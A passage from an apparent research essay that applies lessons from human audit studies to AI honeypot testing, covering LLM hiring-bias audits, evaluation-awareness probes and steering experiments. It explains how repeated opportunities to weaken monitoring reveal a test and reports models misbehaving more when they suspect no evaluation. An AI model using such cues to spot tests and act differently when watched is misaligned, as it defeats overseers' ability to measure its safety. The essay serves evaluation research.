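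If the second same-gender couple gave the study away, leaving those emails out should have raised the gap above the 21 points for the first three rounds, but the estimate was 15.6. The comparison is rough because the published estimates also adjust for the round and for details of the emails. The later rise from 15.6 to 27.2 points came from leaving out only 54 emails. With about sixty officers per group in each round, the gap in a single round has a standard error of roughly 9 points.

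Other patterns in the table do support detection as the explanation. The reply rate for same-gender couples rose from 43% to 60% between the first and third rounds, while the rate for different-gender couples hardly changed. Tiredness or the season should have affected both rates.

The fourth round also allows a comparison that Balfe and colleagues do not discuss. Each officer got two emails from same-gender couples and two from different-gender couples. Officers whose last email came from a different-gender couple had therefore already heard from both same-gender couples, and they replied to that last email 26% of the time. Officers whose last email came from a same-gender couple had heard from only one before, and they replied 43% of the time, even though officers had earlier replied less often to same-gender couples. Hearing from a second same-gender couple may well have put officers off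 replying to anyone. Repetition probably did change their behaviour, but the data are too limited to establish that it hid more than half of the discrimination.

### How much detection it would take

Let *d* be the share of emails that reach someone who has noticed the study, and assume for now that both kinds of email are equally likely to do so. The observed gap is then a weighted average:

observed gap = (1 − *d*) × true gap + *d* × gap among those who noticed

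If people who notice treat everyone alike, the last term is zero. A true gap of 27.2 points would then produce an observed gap of 11.4 only if *d* were 1 − 11.4/27.2, or about 58%, meaning that more than half of the emails reached a suspicious officer.

That figure depends heavily on how officers behave once they become suspicious. If suspicious officers still favoured different-gender couples by 10 points, *d* would have to be (27.2 − 11.4)/(27.2 − 10), or 92%. If they favoured same-gender couples by 10 points, *d* would only have to be 42%. The simplest version, in which suspicious officers favour neither, cannot explain the negative gap in the fourth round, because a mixture of a positive gap and a zero gap is never negative. Either some suspicious officers favoured same-gender couples, or something else, possibly chance, also affected the result.

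The formula changes if one version of an application arouses more suspicion than the other. Employers who have nothing against mothers might call back 10% of the applicants they believe are real. If a fifth of them assume that a résumé listing children is fake and throw it away, the callback rate for those résumés falls to 8%. The study would then report a motherhood penalty that real mothers, who leave their children off their résumés, would never face. Detection can therefore create a gap as well as hide one, which is a good reason to be as strict about unusual signals as Lahey and Beasley are.

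### Three applications at once in Berlin

Weichselbaumer has more direct evidence of detection. In the first round of the German experiment, between December 2010 and March 2011, each Berlin employer received applications from a single heterosexual woman, a married heterosexual woman and a lesbian. The women had equal qualifications but different names, photographs, schools, employers and page layouts. Among the first 100 firms contacted, one asked outright whether this was a test, and another told the job portal about what looked like testing. Weichselbaumer then stopped the round.

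German employers had particular reasons to be alert. A 2006 law allowed rejected applicants to sue for discrimination, and a few people were trying to make a living from such claims. An employer who received two similar applications, one from a minority applicant, might suspect that someone was preparing a lawsuit. The press had also recently covered a correspondence study that used Turkish names. The same applications might have gone unnoticed in another country, or in Germany ten years earlier.

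From May 2011, Weichselbaumer sent each employer only one application. Analysing both Berlin rounds together without adjusting for this change gave single lesbian applicants an advantage of about 10 points over single heterosexual women, which disappeared once the analysis included the adjustment. In the round with three applications, the single heterosexual woman's chance of a callback was between 16 and 29 points lower, depending on what else the analysis included.

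Weichselbaumer concludes that suspicious employers held back callbacks mainly from the applicant they would normally prefer, perhaps to appear friendly to minorities. There is strong evidence that that applicant's callbacks fell, but she may not have lost more than the other women, because the differences could be due to chance. The two rounds also took place at different times, although some versions of the analysis adjust for that.

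In the Berlin part of this experiment, sending one application per employer had revealed no clear discrimination, and sending three at once made employers seem to prefer the lesbian applicant. Balfe and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where detection shrank the estimate of discrimination, but that doesn't quite fit the Berlin results, because there was no clear discrimination for detection to hide. Weichselbaumer did find discrimination in Munich, where each employer received one application. The single heterosexual woman got a callback from 45% of employers there, and both lesbian applicants did 11 to 12 percentage points worse.

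Only about 2% of the Berlin firms revealed their suspicion, far too few to account for a fall of 16 points or more. If detection caused that fall, most employers who noticed kept quiet. An audit researcher who receives no complaints therefore has little reason to assume that nobody noticed.

### Spillovers without suspicion

An employer who suspects nothing may still respond to one application differently because of another. *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?* (Phillips, 2019) examines this kind of spillover. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés in batches of four, two with white names and two with Black names, so a résumé with a white name competed against two Black names, while a résumé with a Black name competed against only one. Changing the name on a résumé also changed its competition, and the gap in callbacks combines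 both effects.

A strong rival could hurt an applicant by taking the last interview slot, or help if the employer judges the batch as a whole and would advertise again if it looked poor. In the 2017 draft of the paper, Phillips writes β for the direct effect of a name and δ for the size of the spillover relative to it. The experiment then measures β − δβ. If a Black-sounding name directly lowers an applicant's callback rate by 10 percentage points and δ is 0.2, the study finds a gap of 8 points.

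Phillips could not estimate δ from the names, because Bertrand and Mullainathan had fixed the racial mix of each batch. But they had assigned the addresses at random without balancing them within a batch, so some applicants happened to have rivals from richer neighbourhoods. Phillips found that doubling the neighbourhood income of all of an applicant's rivals raised the rivals' callback rate by 4.8 percentage points and the applicant's by 4.6. Using several existing experiments, Phillips estimates that correcting for the applicant pool would raise measured discrimination by 30% on average. This assumes that race spills over in the same proportion as other characteristics, which is difficult to test.

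When few people apply, the bias can go the other way. If an employer has one interview slot, no other candidates and a slight preference for white applicants, a researcher who sends a single application will get the interview whatever the name. If the researcher sends two, the white applicant gets it every time, and a slight preference looks like total exclusion. Balfe and colleagues call this induced competition and argue that it did not affect their own study, because mortgage applicants do not compete for a single place. Lahey and Beasley mention that employers who see both versions in a paired design may also compare them more deliberately and so discriminate less than usual.

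Sending each employer a single application avoids all of these problems but gives up the statistical power that pairing provides. Phillips would also accept several applications per employer if the researcher draws the name on each one independently, so that some employers receive only Black names or only white ones. Balfe and colleagues would accept one email of each kind, which limits detection but would leave the spillovers in place in a job market.

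### Repetition and pairing in honeypot tests

The audit researchers wrote about people, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference. It seems safest where it depends on arithmetic rather than psychology. Suppose that one real code review in 50 gives an agent an opportunity to weaken its own monitoring, that every honeypot does, and that one task in 1,000 is a honeypot. Each opportunity could be plausible by itself, like an email from a same-gender couple, but it multiplies the odds of a test by 50. After one opportunity, the probability that the task is a test is only about 5%. After two independent opportunities in the same session it is 71%, and after three it is over 99%.

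A careless company may leave several faults in the same code, so real faults are not fully independent, and a second opportunity would reveal somewhat less than this. A model may also fail to draw the conclusion. But the clue would remain however realistic the individual files were.

Testers of AI agents can fix this problem more easily than Balfe and colleagues could. If runs share no memory, a tester can limit each session to one opportunity and still run thousands of sessions. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the tester faces the same problem that arose with the loan officers.

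Testers also have less reason to use pairing because they can start afresh with each copy of a model. An audit researcher who wants the same employer's response to two names has to show that employer both, whereas a tester can give the version with a motive and the version without one to separate copies of the same model. Putting both versions in one session would make the comparison more precise if the agent's responses to them tend to be correlated, but two nearly identical tasks also reveal what the tester has changed. Two matched résumés in one prompt give a model the same clue.

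Template bias is harder to avoid, because every run of the monitor upgrade uses the same template. Software like Resume Randomizer could vary the company, the programming language, the engineer who asks for the review and the reason for the upgrade. But a codebase is harder to keep consistent than a one- or two-page résumé, because it has thousands of files that refer to one another. A single log that still contains the previous company's name could expose the test. Testers may do better to borrow real code and change as little of it as possible, much as audit researchers borrow real résumés.

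Testers could also measure the effect of repetition directly by randomly giving half of the runs an earlier opportunity to misbehave and the other half a harmless task of similar length, then comparing what the agents do at an identical later opportunity. If they misbehave there in 0.4% of runs after the harmless task and in 0.1% after the earlier opportunity, repetition has probably made them more cautious. They may have become suspicious, or an agent that has just done an honest review may tend to continue in the same way.

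Even if suspicion is the whole explanation, the comparison measures only the suspicion that the earlier opportunity added. Some agents may already have been suspicious at their first opportunity, so the 0.4% may be too low. The same doubt applies to the 27.2 points in the mortgage study, because some loan officers may have found even the first email odd.

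## Audit studies run on language models

Several research groups have now sent matched applications to language models instead of employers. Their experiments show which parts of the audit method work on models, which until now could only be judged by analogy. The models in these studies judge applicants and use no tools, and a biased decision is not sabotage, so the lessons drawn here for honeypot tests are still inferences.

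### One applicant per prompt

An early example, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers gave each applicant eight identities by changing the name, pronouns and other clues to race and gender. Eight models generally scored women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above white ones.

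The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not ask the employers what a name suggested, so they asked passers-by.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a larger audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Fourteen models read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to call the applicant back.

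GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would lose statistical significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods changed the direction of the bias. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 alone is weak evidence about its whole generation of models.

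Approval rates also varied widely between models, from 13% of profiles to 91% for GPT-3.5, so Heckman and Siegelman's objection could apply here. By the formula given earlier, a model that penalised neither group would produce GPT-3.5's gap if the spread for Black names were 1.1 times that for white names. In a model that approved fewer than half of applicants, the same difference in spread would favour Black names, so the direction of the gap could reverse without any change in bias.

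The other models do not fit this explanation well. GLM-5.1 approved 65% of profiles, so the wider spread should have favoured white names, but it favoured Black names by 1.6 points. GPT-oss-120b approved 13%. At that rate, the same spread would give Black names an advantage of about 2.3 points, but the actual gap was close to zero. One difference in spread common to all the models can't explain these results, though spreads may vary between models.

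### What a one-word answer can show

Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so each model gives its most likely answer. If the probability of "yes" is 70% for one name and 60% for the other, the model answers "yes" both times and the difference disappears, but if the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the answers differ. The measured gap between names therefore depends on how many applicants are close calls, and it can be smaller or larger than the underlying difference in probabilities.

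Differences within individual pairs are even harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two profiles different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, with 2,183 of those favouring the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Some of these differences may have had nothing to do with the names, because identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that audits rarely compare how often answers change when the attribute changes with how often they change when the same request is repeated. Random changes should roughly cancel out in Gao and colleagues' average gap, but they make it risky to attribute the difference in any one pair to discrimination.

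The researchers also suppressed the reasoning that some models do before answering. Their results are good evidence about quick verdicts on thousands of varied postings, but weaker evidence about a screening system that reasons first. The one-word answers don't show whether a model suspected a test.

### Transparent and disguised comparisons

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked fourteen models to judge appeals from fictitious people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk based the appeals on 1.3 million real fundraising campaigns. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5. They also compared several applicants at once, by ranking groups of appeals and by dividing $10,000 among the people in a group.

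Lukk presented these groups, or bundles, in two ways. A transparent race bundle contains the same appeal four times, under names such as Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. In a disguised bundle, each name comes with a different story, so no single prompt looks like a matched comparison. Each race appears equally often with each story across the whole set, so the researcher can separate the effect of race from the effect of the story.

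The typical model split the money equally in every transparent race bundle but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups was $36 in transparent bundles and $121 in disguised ones. For gender, the gap rose from $25 to $102.

Lukk gives three possible reasons for the equal splits. The models may have recognised an audit and behaved well, or they may have reacted to prompts that resembled bias tests in their training data. Equal shares may also be the right answer to identical appeals. Lukk objects to this last explanation because a principle of equal treatment should hold in disguised bundles too.

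Part of the $121 may be noise, however. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so chance differences add to the total instead of cancelling out. This affects models that compare the stories, but not those that always split equally. If individual awards varied by $700 for reasons unrelated to race, two groups of 120 awards would typically differ by about $70 by chance. Bundles that varied only the stories would have shown how large this noise was, but Lukk's benchmark has none, because wherever it holds race and gender fixed, it varies the cause of each person's need.

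Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, added bundles of that kind. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). They used 12 applicant profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and put every profile under the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated single profiles, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked bundles of four, with ties allowed.

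To find out what the models recognised, the researchers showed a model, in a fresh session, the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five answers, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias". The other let the model answer in its own words, and a keyword rule picked out answers that mentioned fairness or bias.

| What the model saw | Bundles ranked as a tie | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, multiple choice |
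|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent: one profile under names of four races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Irrelevant detail: one profile, names from one group, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Disguised: four different profiles, names of four races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Placebo: four different profiles, names from one group | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| Single profile | – | 0% | 50% (average of the five models) |

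### False positives in recognition probes

The multiple-choice answers probably overstate how often the disguise failed. The models picked "fairness test" for 70% of bundles, but they also picked it for 74% of placebo bundles, in which all four names came from the same racial and gender group and there was no demographic comparison to recognise. Listing the option most likely suggested the answer, which would also explain why the models chose it for half of the single profiles.

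The two versions of the question produced very different rates of models calling bundles fairness tests, but both are usable because the placebo bundles provide a baseline. Models did not call disguised bundles fairness tests more often than placebo ones in either version, so the disguise seems to have hidden the racial comparison.

The models may still have recognised the request as a test. The keyword rule counted only answers about fairness or bias, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not validate it independently. A model that answered "this checks whether I can rank applications" would have counted as unaware. The 2% is therefore a low estimate of how often models recognised a fairness audit, and it is little guide to how often they suspected another kind of test. That broader suspicion matters more for a honeypot test.

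Other kinds of probe give false positives too. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. She then rewrote ordinary user requests in a benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. After she retrained it on tests and ordinary requests that each came in both formats, the figure fell to 7.2%. The first classifier had mostly been detecting the benchmark format. This weakens the earlier finding that such classifiers can separate test prompts from real ones, except where researchers also varied the format.

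Li and colleagues had a similar worry that most of their own questions mention evaluation, which may lead a model to answer from keywords. They added three questions that don't mention it, such as whether a conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. Their main score is less vulnerable than a raw percentage because a model that answers "test" every time does no better than guessing.

Honeypot testers could borrow the idea of a placebo and measure how often an agent calls ordinary work a test. If the agent says this about 40% of honeypot scenarios and 35% of ordinary tasks, the scenarios are hardly more suspicious than real work. Their placebo would have to be different, though. It has to use records of real work, because a honeypot scenario with the temptation removed is still a test, and an agent that calls it one is right.

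### Why the ties are hard to explain

The ties in Vohra and Ravikiran's transparent bundles are not specific to race, even though they look like models hiding a preference once they notice the audit. The models also tied every bundle that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

Lukk had argued that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because models almost never split equally in transparent bundles that varied the cause of someone's need. But many people think this cause affects how much help a person deserves, whereas few think a hobby matters to a job application.

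Recognition could still be responsible for the ties, because models called the hobby and neighbourhood bundles fairness tests just as often. Models usually recognised the types of bundle with identical content as fairness tests, but rarely described the types with different content that way. The data therefore fit equally well whether the models tied the applications because they recognised a test or because the applications were the same. A fair screener that suspected nothing would also rank four copies of one résumé equally, especially when the instructions allow ties.

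Researchers could separate these explanations by testing bundles that have only one of the two features. For instance, they could take a disguised bundle, add a note saying that it belongs to a fairness audit, and see whether the rankings change.

The transparent bundles are uninformative in either case, because a tie gives no estimate of bias. Pairing similar applications raises the risk of detection with human subjects but can still reveal a gap, whereas putting identical applications in one prompt made it impossible to measure bias in these models.

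### A null result and its limits

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic groups, three fields and three question formats. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. They mainly wanted to know whether the reversal Lukk found in charity appeals would also occur in hiring. The models Lukk tested rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white ones when given one appeal at a time, but ranked Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower when comparing several.

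The main test looked for such a reversal among Black job applicants, an odd choice because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Neither this test nor the same test for the other groups found a reversal, but the intervals were wide enough to include effects as large as Lukk's.

A failure to find a gap means little unless the study could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but their intervals included zero. The analysis can therefore detect large gaps, but not gaps as small as those in dispute.

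Planting disparities also tests only the last step of the audit, from rankings to results. The planted disparities would have appeared even if the models had not noticed the names. Gaebler and colleagues checked for this by asking about each applicant's race and gender, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure it. Other bias researchers also plant effects. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) injected shifts to test an audit of models in eight languages. A tester of AI agents could similarly insert known sabotage into some records to see whether the judge finds it. A prompted model organism tests more of the steps, because it has to notice the opportunity for sabotage and act on it.

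Vohra and Ravikiran's better evidence is that their hiring data rule out a gap as large as Lukk's. After seeing the first results, they collected another 12,000 ranked applications. The combined data rule out a Black–white gap above 0.052 positions, which is less than the 0.067 that Lukk reported for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, the study could not reliably detect a penalty of that size.

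Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half of Lukk's figure. Neither difference remained statistically significant after the correction, but both are in the same direction as the findings of Lukk and of Gaebler and colleagues, so a small advantage for Black names seems more likely than none.

The yes-or-no decisions are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they appear. The callback gap in hiring was only 0.2 points, but the test used just 12 profiles, and the models shortlisted 56% of the applications. If most of the profiles were clear cases, changing the name could not have changed most of the decisions. Gao and colleagues used thousands of different profiles and postings, which probably included many more close calls.

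Vohra and Ravikiran also reran part of Lukk's experiment, using the original appeals and their own five models. The Asian ranking penalty was 0.064 positions, almost the same as Lukk's, and the Black rating advantage was 0.193 points, about twice Lukk's. Both intervals included zero, so the rerun supports little beyond the direction of Lukk's results. Vohra and Ravikiran did not ask models to divide money, so they did not test the difference between $36 and $121.

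Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that Lukk's ban on ties may have caused part of the reversal, but Lukk's data make it unlikely that the ban was the main cause. They calculate that the Asian penalty in those data was 0.075 positions in disguised bundles and 0.050 in transparent ones. Lukk's models hardly ever tried to tie disguised applications, and Vohra and Ravikiran's models never did, even though they were allowed to. The ban can therefore have had little effect in disguised bundles, where the penalty was larger.

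### Effects of the audit itself

The order of the applications mattered about as much as any other factor in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. In disguised bundles, the first applicant gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between the two could be due to chance. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), four models also changed their choice between two résumés when the order changed, although the researchers found little or no bias from names. Rotating the order, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, keeps position from favouring one group, but it can't correct for an unbalanced set of applications.

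When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a smaller set of hiring profiles, Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower. But in that set, the Black names had been given to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. In a like-for-like comparison, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found a larger distortion when models compared two résumés. The 620 résumés had no names, but most mentioned activities or interests that hinted at the applicant's background. When nine models had to choose a winner, they selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. American regulators treat a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign. When the models could declare ties, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disparity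 disappeared.

Forcing a model to choose between résumés turns a tiny preference into a win or a loss. When the same models scored résumés from 0 to 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points. When forced to choose, they mostly picked the résumé listed first, and they also preferred a résumé with a neutral extra passage to one without it.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. It poorly measures how differently the models value the applicants, but it would be a real disparity at a company whose software makes a model choose between two equal candidates. A honeypot scenario that offers only sabotage or obedience constrains an agent in a similar way. Some of the sabotage might disappear if the agent could also stop and ask a question, so the scenario should give it the same options it has in real work.

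### When realistic details change the result

Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison, but their prompts were still bare instructions to return numbers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the context around single résumés. In their plain prompts, they asked a model to screen a candidate and told it not to discriminate. In the realistic prompts, they kept that instruction and added the name and location of a real company and a description of its culture. In some of these, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

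With plain prompts, four open models showed gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. When the prompts included details about Meta, the gap in Mistral's model rose to 11 points. The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all settings, the largest gaps reached 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

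The models may have recognised the plain prompts as tests and behaved better, or the added context may have made them more selective, which could have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks did not measure suspicion. Suppose a model always favours Black applicants by a quarter of a standard deviation. If it accepts 97% of white applicants, it accepts about 98% of Black ones. If the added context makes it stricter and it accepts only 50% of white applicants, it accepts about 60% of Black ones. The gap grows from about 1 percentage point to 10 with no change in the preference. Comparing acceptance rates across the settings would show how much of the increase stricter selection explains.

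Reasoning had an inconsistent effect. When the commercial models reasoned before answering, the gap produced by Meta's details disappeared, but it returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the Black advantage in ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, a change that could be due to chance. Neither result is enough to predict what Gao and colleagues would have found with reasoning on.

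The written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning mentioned neither.

### Where the results conflict

When recent models judge one applicant at a time, most of these studies find either no clear racial gap or one that favours Black applicants. The size of the gap varies much more between studies than its direction, from a few hundredths of a standard deviation in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings to 12 percentage points in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts.

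Even the direction of the gender gap depends on the question. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women 1.85 percentage points more often than for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had the same model estimate salaries as a recruiter, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for men. All five models they tested gave higher estimates for men, by about 1% to 3%.

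Part of that gap came from wording, because the men's résumés used adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's used ones such as "empathetic". When both versions used the same adjectives, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the recruiter's pay estimate in three of the four models tested. A model can apparently be more likely to select a woman for an interview and still predict lower pay for her.

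Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. Eight tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models by bias agreed no better than chance. The models mostly favoured women when a test forced a decision, but tended to follow stereotypes in free writing.

The models might have been too similar to rank, so the researchers added six weaker ones. Several tests then became more internally consistent, but they still did not agree with one another, which suggests that they measure different things. If honeypot scenarios differ as much as these tests do, a model that sabotages less than another in a code review might sabotage more in a different task.

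## Experiments that change whether a model thinks it is being tested

Karvonen and Marks's experiment doesn't show whether reduced suspicion caused the larger gaps they found with realistic prompts. Comparing runs where the model mentioned a test with runs where it didn't can't show this either, because the requests that make a model suspicious are often the most blatantly harmful ones, which it might have refused anyway. To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers have to change it while keeping the request the same.

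Observing when a model mentions a test and experimentally changing how often it thinks about tests can give opposite results. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) first observed how open models responded to harmful requests. Of the passages of QwQ-32B's reasoning that mentioned a test, 16% came from responses that carried out the request, compared with 39% of passages that did not mention one. The researchers then altered the model so that it thought about tests more often and gave it a different set of harmful tasks. It carried out 56% of those that named real institutions, up from 36% before the change. The two sets of requests are not directly comparable, but Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the first pattern arose because the requests that aroused no suspicion were less harmful.

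### Editing what the model writes

A researcher can stop a model partway through its written reasoning, delete or insert a remark about being tested, and let it continue. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, manipulated reasoning about tests in a study of training meant to prevent scheming. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed such reasoning and less common when they introduced it. The training had reduced covert misbehaviour, but it had also made the models more aware of their situation, so this awareness may account for part of the reduction.

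In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing and 2% of the runs where it suspects a test. If training raises the share of runs where it suspects a test from 20% to 60% and changes nothing else, the observed misbehavior rate falls from 8.4% to 5.2%. The model looks safer, but it still misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing.

In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites it for the finding that models that mention a test often behave more safely. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi et al., 2026) cites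 it for an experiment in which editing the reasoning reduced refusals. But Donnelly et al. also mention a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the answers only slightly, if at all.

These results need not conflict, because the studies used different models and tasks. Editing the text may also fail to change the model's belief. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) trained two coding models to use type hints more often when a task looked like a test. Type hints are optional labels that state what kind of data a variable holds, so the habit is harmless and easy to count. The researchers then regenerated parts of the first model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like settings.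 The remaining gap in the second model was 65.3 points.

Both models had learned the behavior in training and may not have needed to reason to produce it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can treat tests differently without writing anything about them, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models do this.

### Awareness without words

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's attempt to measure how often its own models recognise an evaluation. Using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, Anthropic found signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. It found such signs in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

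The large difference suggests that the tool was not finding suspicion everywhere. However, the tests were coding tasks, while the comparison group was made up of conversations. Devbunova's classifier mostly responded to the format of a request, and something similar could have inflated this difference. A comparison with real coding work would be more convincing.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports published with its new models, also show why written mentions of being evaluated are hard to interpret. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 made such mentions in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. Donnelly and colleagues describe AISI's comparison of two earlier models, which appears in the Opus 4.6 card. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet the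 rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less suspicious. Direct questions can also mislead, as Vohra and Ravikiran's placebo bundles showed, because a model that calls more things a test will correctly label more of the real tests. Opus 4.6 may have been better at spotting evaluations, more inclined to answer yes, or both.

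*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no written mentions of being tested in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, even in scenarios designed to tempt agents into misbehaviour. The awareness that did appear depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked, and it disappeared when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on their own thinking from the models' prompts. A tester who adds a request for careful reflection to an agent's standing instructions, to make its reasoning more informative, may therefore also make the agent more suspicious.

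Internal measurements could in principle fill the gap, but researchers can't check them without knowing when a silent model is aware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared an internal measure of awareness with what six models wrote in response to 1,000 test prompts. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the models the best result was no better than a random direction in the model's internal activity. The correlations were low partly because written hints of awareness can be very rare. One model, Nemotron, produced even a weak hint in only 0.17% of its answers, and at that rate a measure that predicted every hint would still have a rank correlation of only about 0.07.

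Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve the problem by building a model that signals its awareness with a symbol. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but not to discuss tests in its reasoning. The sign then served as a label for the model's awareness in each run.

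How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers by default, 94% when they described the interaction as an evaluation in the instructions, and 0% when they said it was not one. Calling the interaction a deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

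The researchers then tested three families of methods for detecting awareness from internal activity before the sign appeared. On Li and colleagues' scale, where 0.5 is guessing, the three families at their best had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four sets of prompts. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best of many variants.

The model itself has a more serious limitation for honeypot testers. Its section sign tended to appear where the original model had remarked that something looked like a test question, such as a multiple-choice item, but not where it had wondered whether a user was testing it, which is closer to what an agent would suspect in a honeypot. In two sets of agent tasks, the sign appeared in at most 6.3% of runs, even when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. The methods have therefore failed at recognising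 a model's reaction to exam questions, and nobody has yet used this model to check whether they work on agents.

### Steering the belief from inside

If what a model says doesn't reliably show what it believes, researchers can try to change its internal activity directly. Steering usually starts with recording that activity on contrasting texts, such as prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an evaluator. The average difference between the two gives a direction, and adding or subtracting it while the model runs should raise or lower the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

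*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether steering restores the behaviour a model would show in real use. The researchers trained a model to write type hints during evaluations and to treat a particular cue as proof that it was being evaluated. Steering suppressed the habit even when the cue was present. The researchers had extracted the steering direction from the model before this training, so the direction could not simply have encoded the new habit.

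This is good evidence that steering can work, because the researchers knew how the model was supposed to behave outside tests. With an ordinary model, that behaviour is what the tester is trying to find out.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic applied a related method to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned evaluations less and misbehaved more. In the speaker's view, this is what one would expect if suspicion had been restraining the model's misbehaviour.

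Suppressing these features may have undone some of the model's alignment training as well as reducing its suspicion, because the researchers had selected features that became more prominent during that training. Both effects would increase misbehaviour, but only an increase caused by reduced suspicion would mean that the original test had made the model look too safe.

### Neurons that carry suspicion and refusal together

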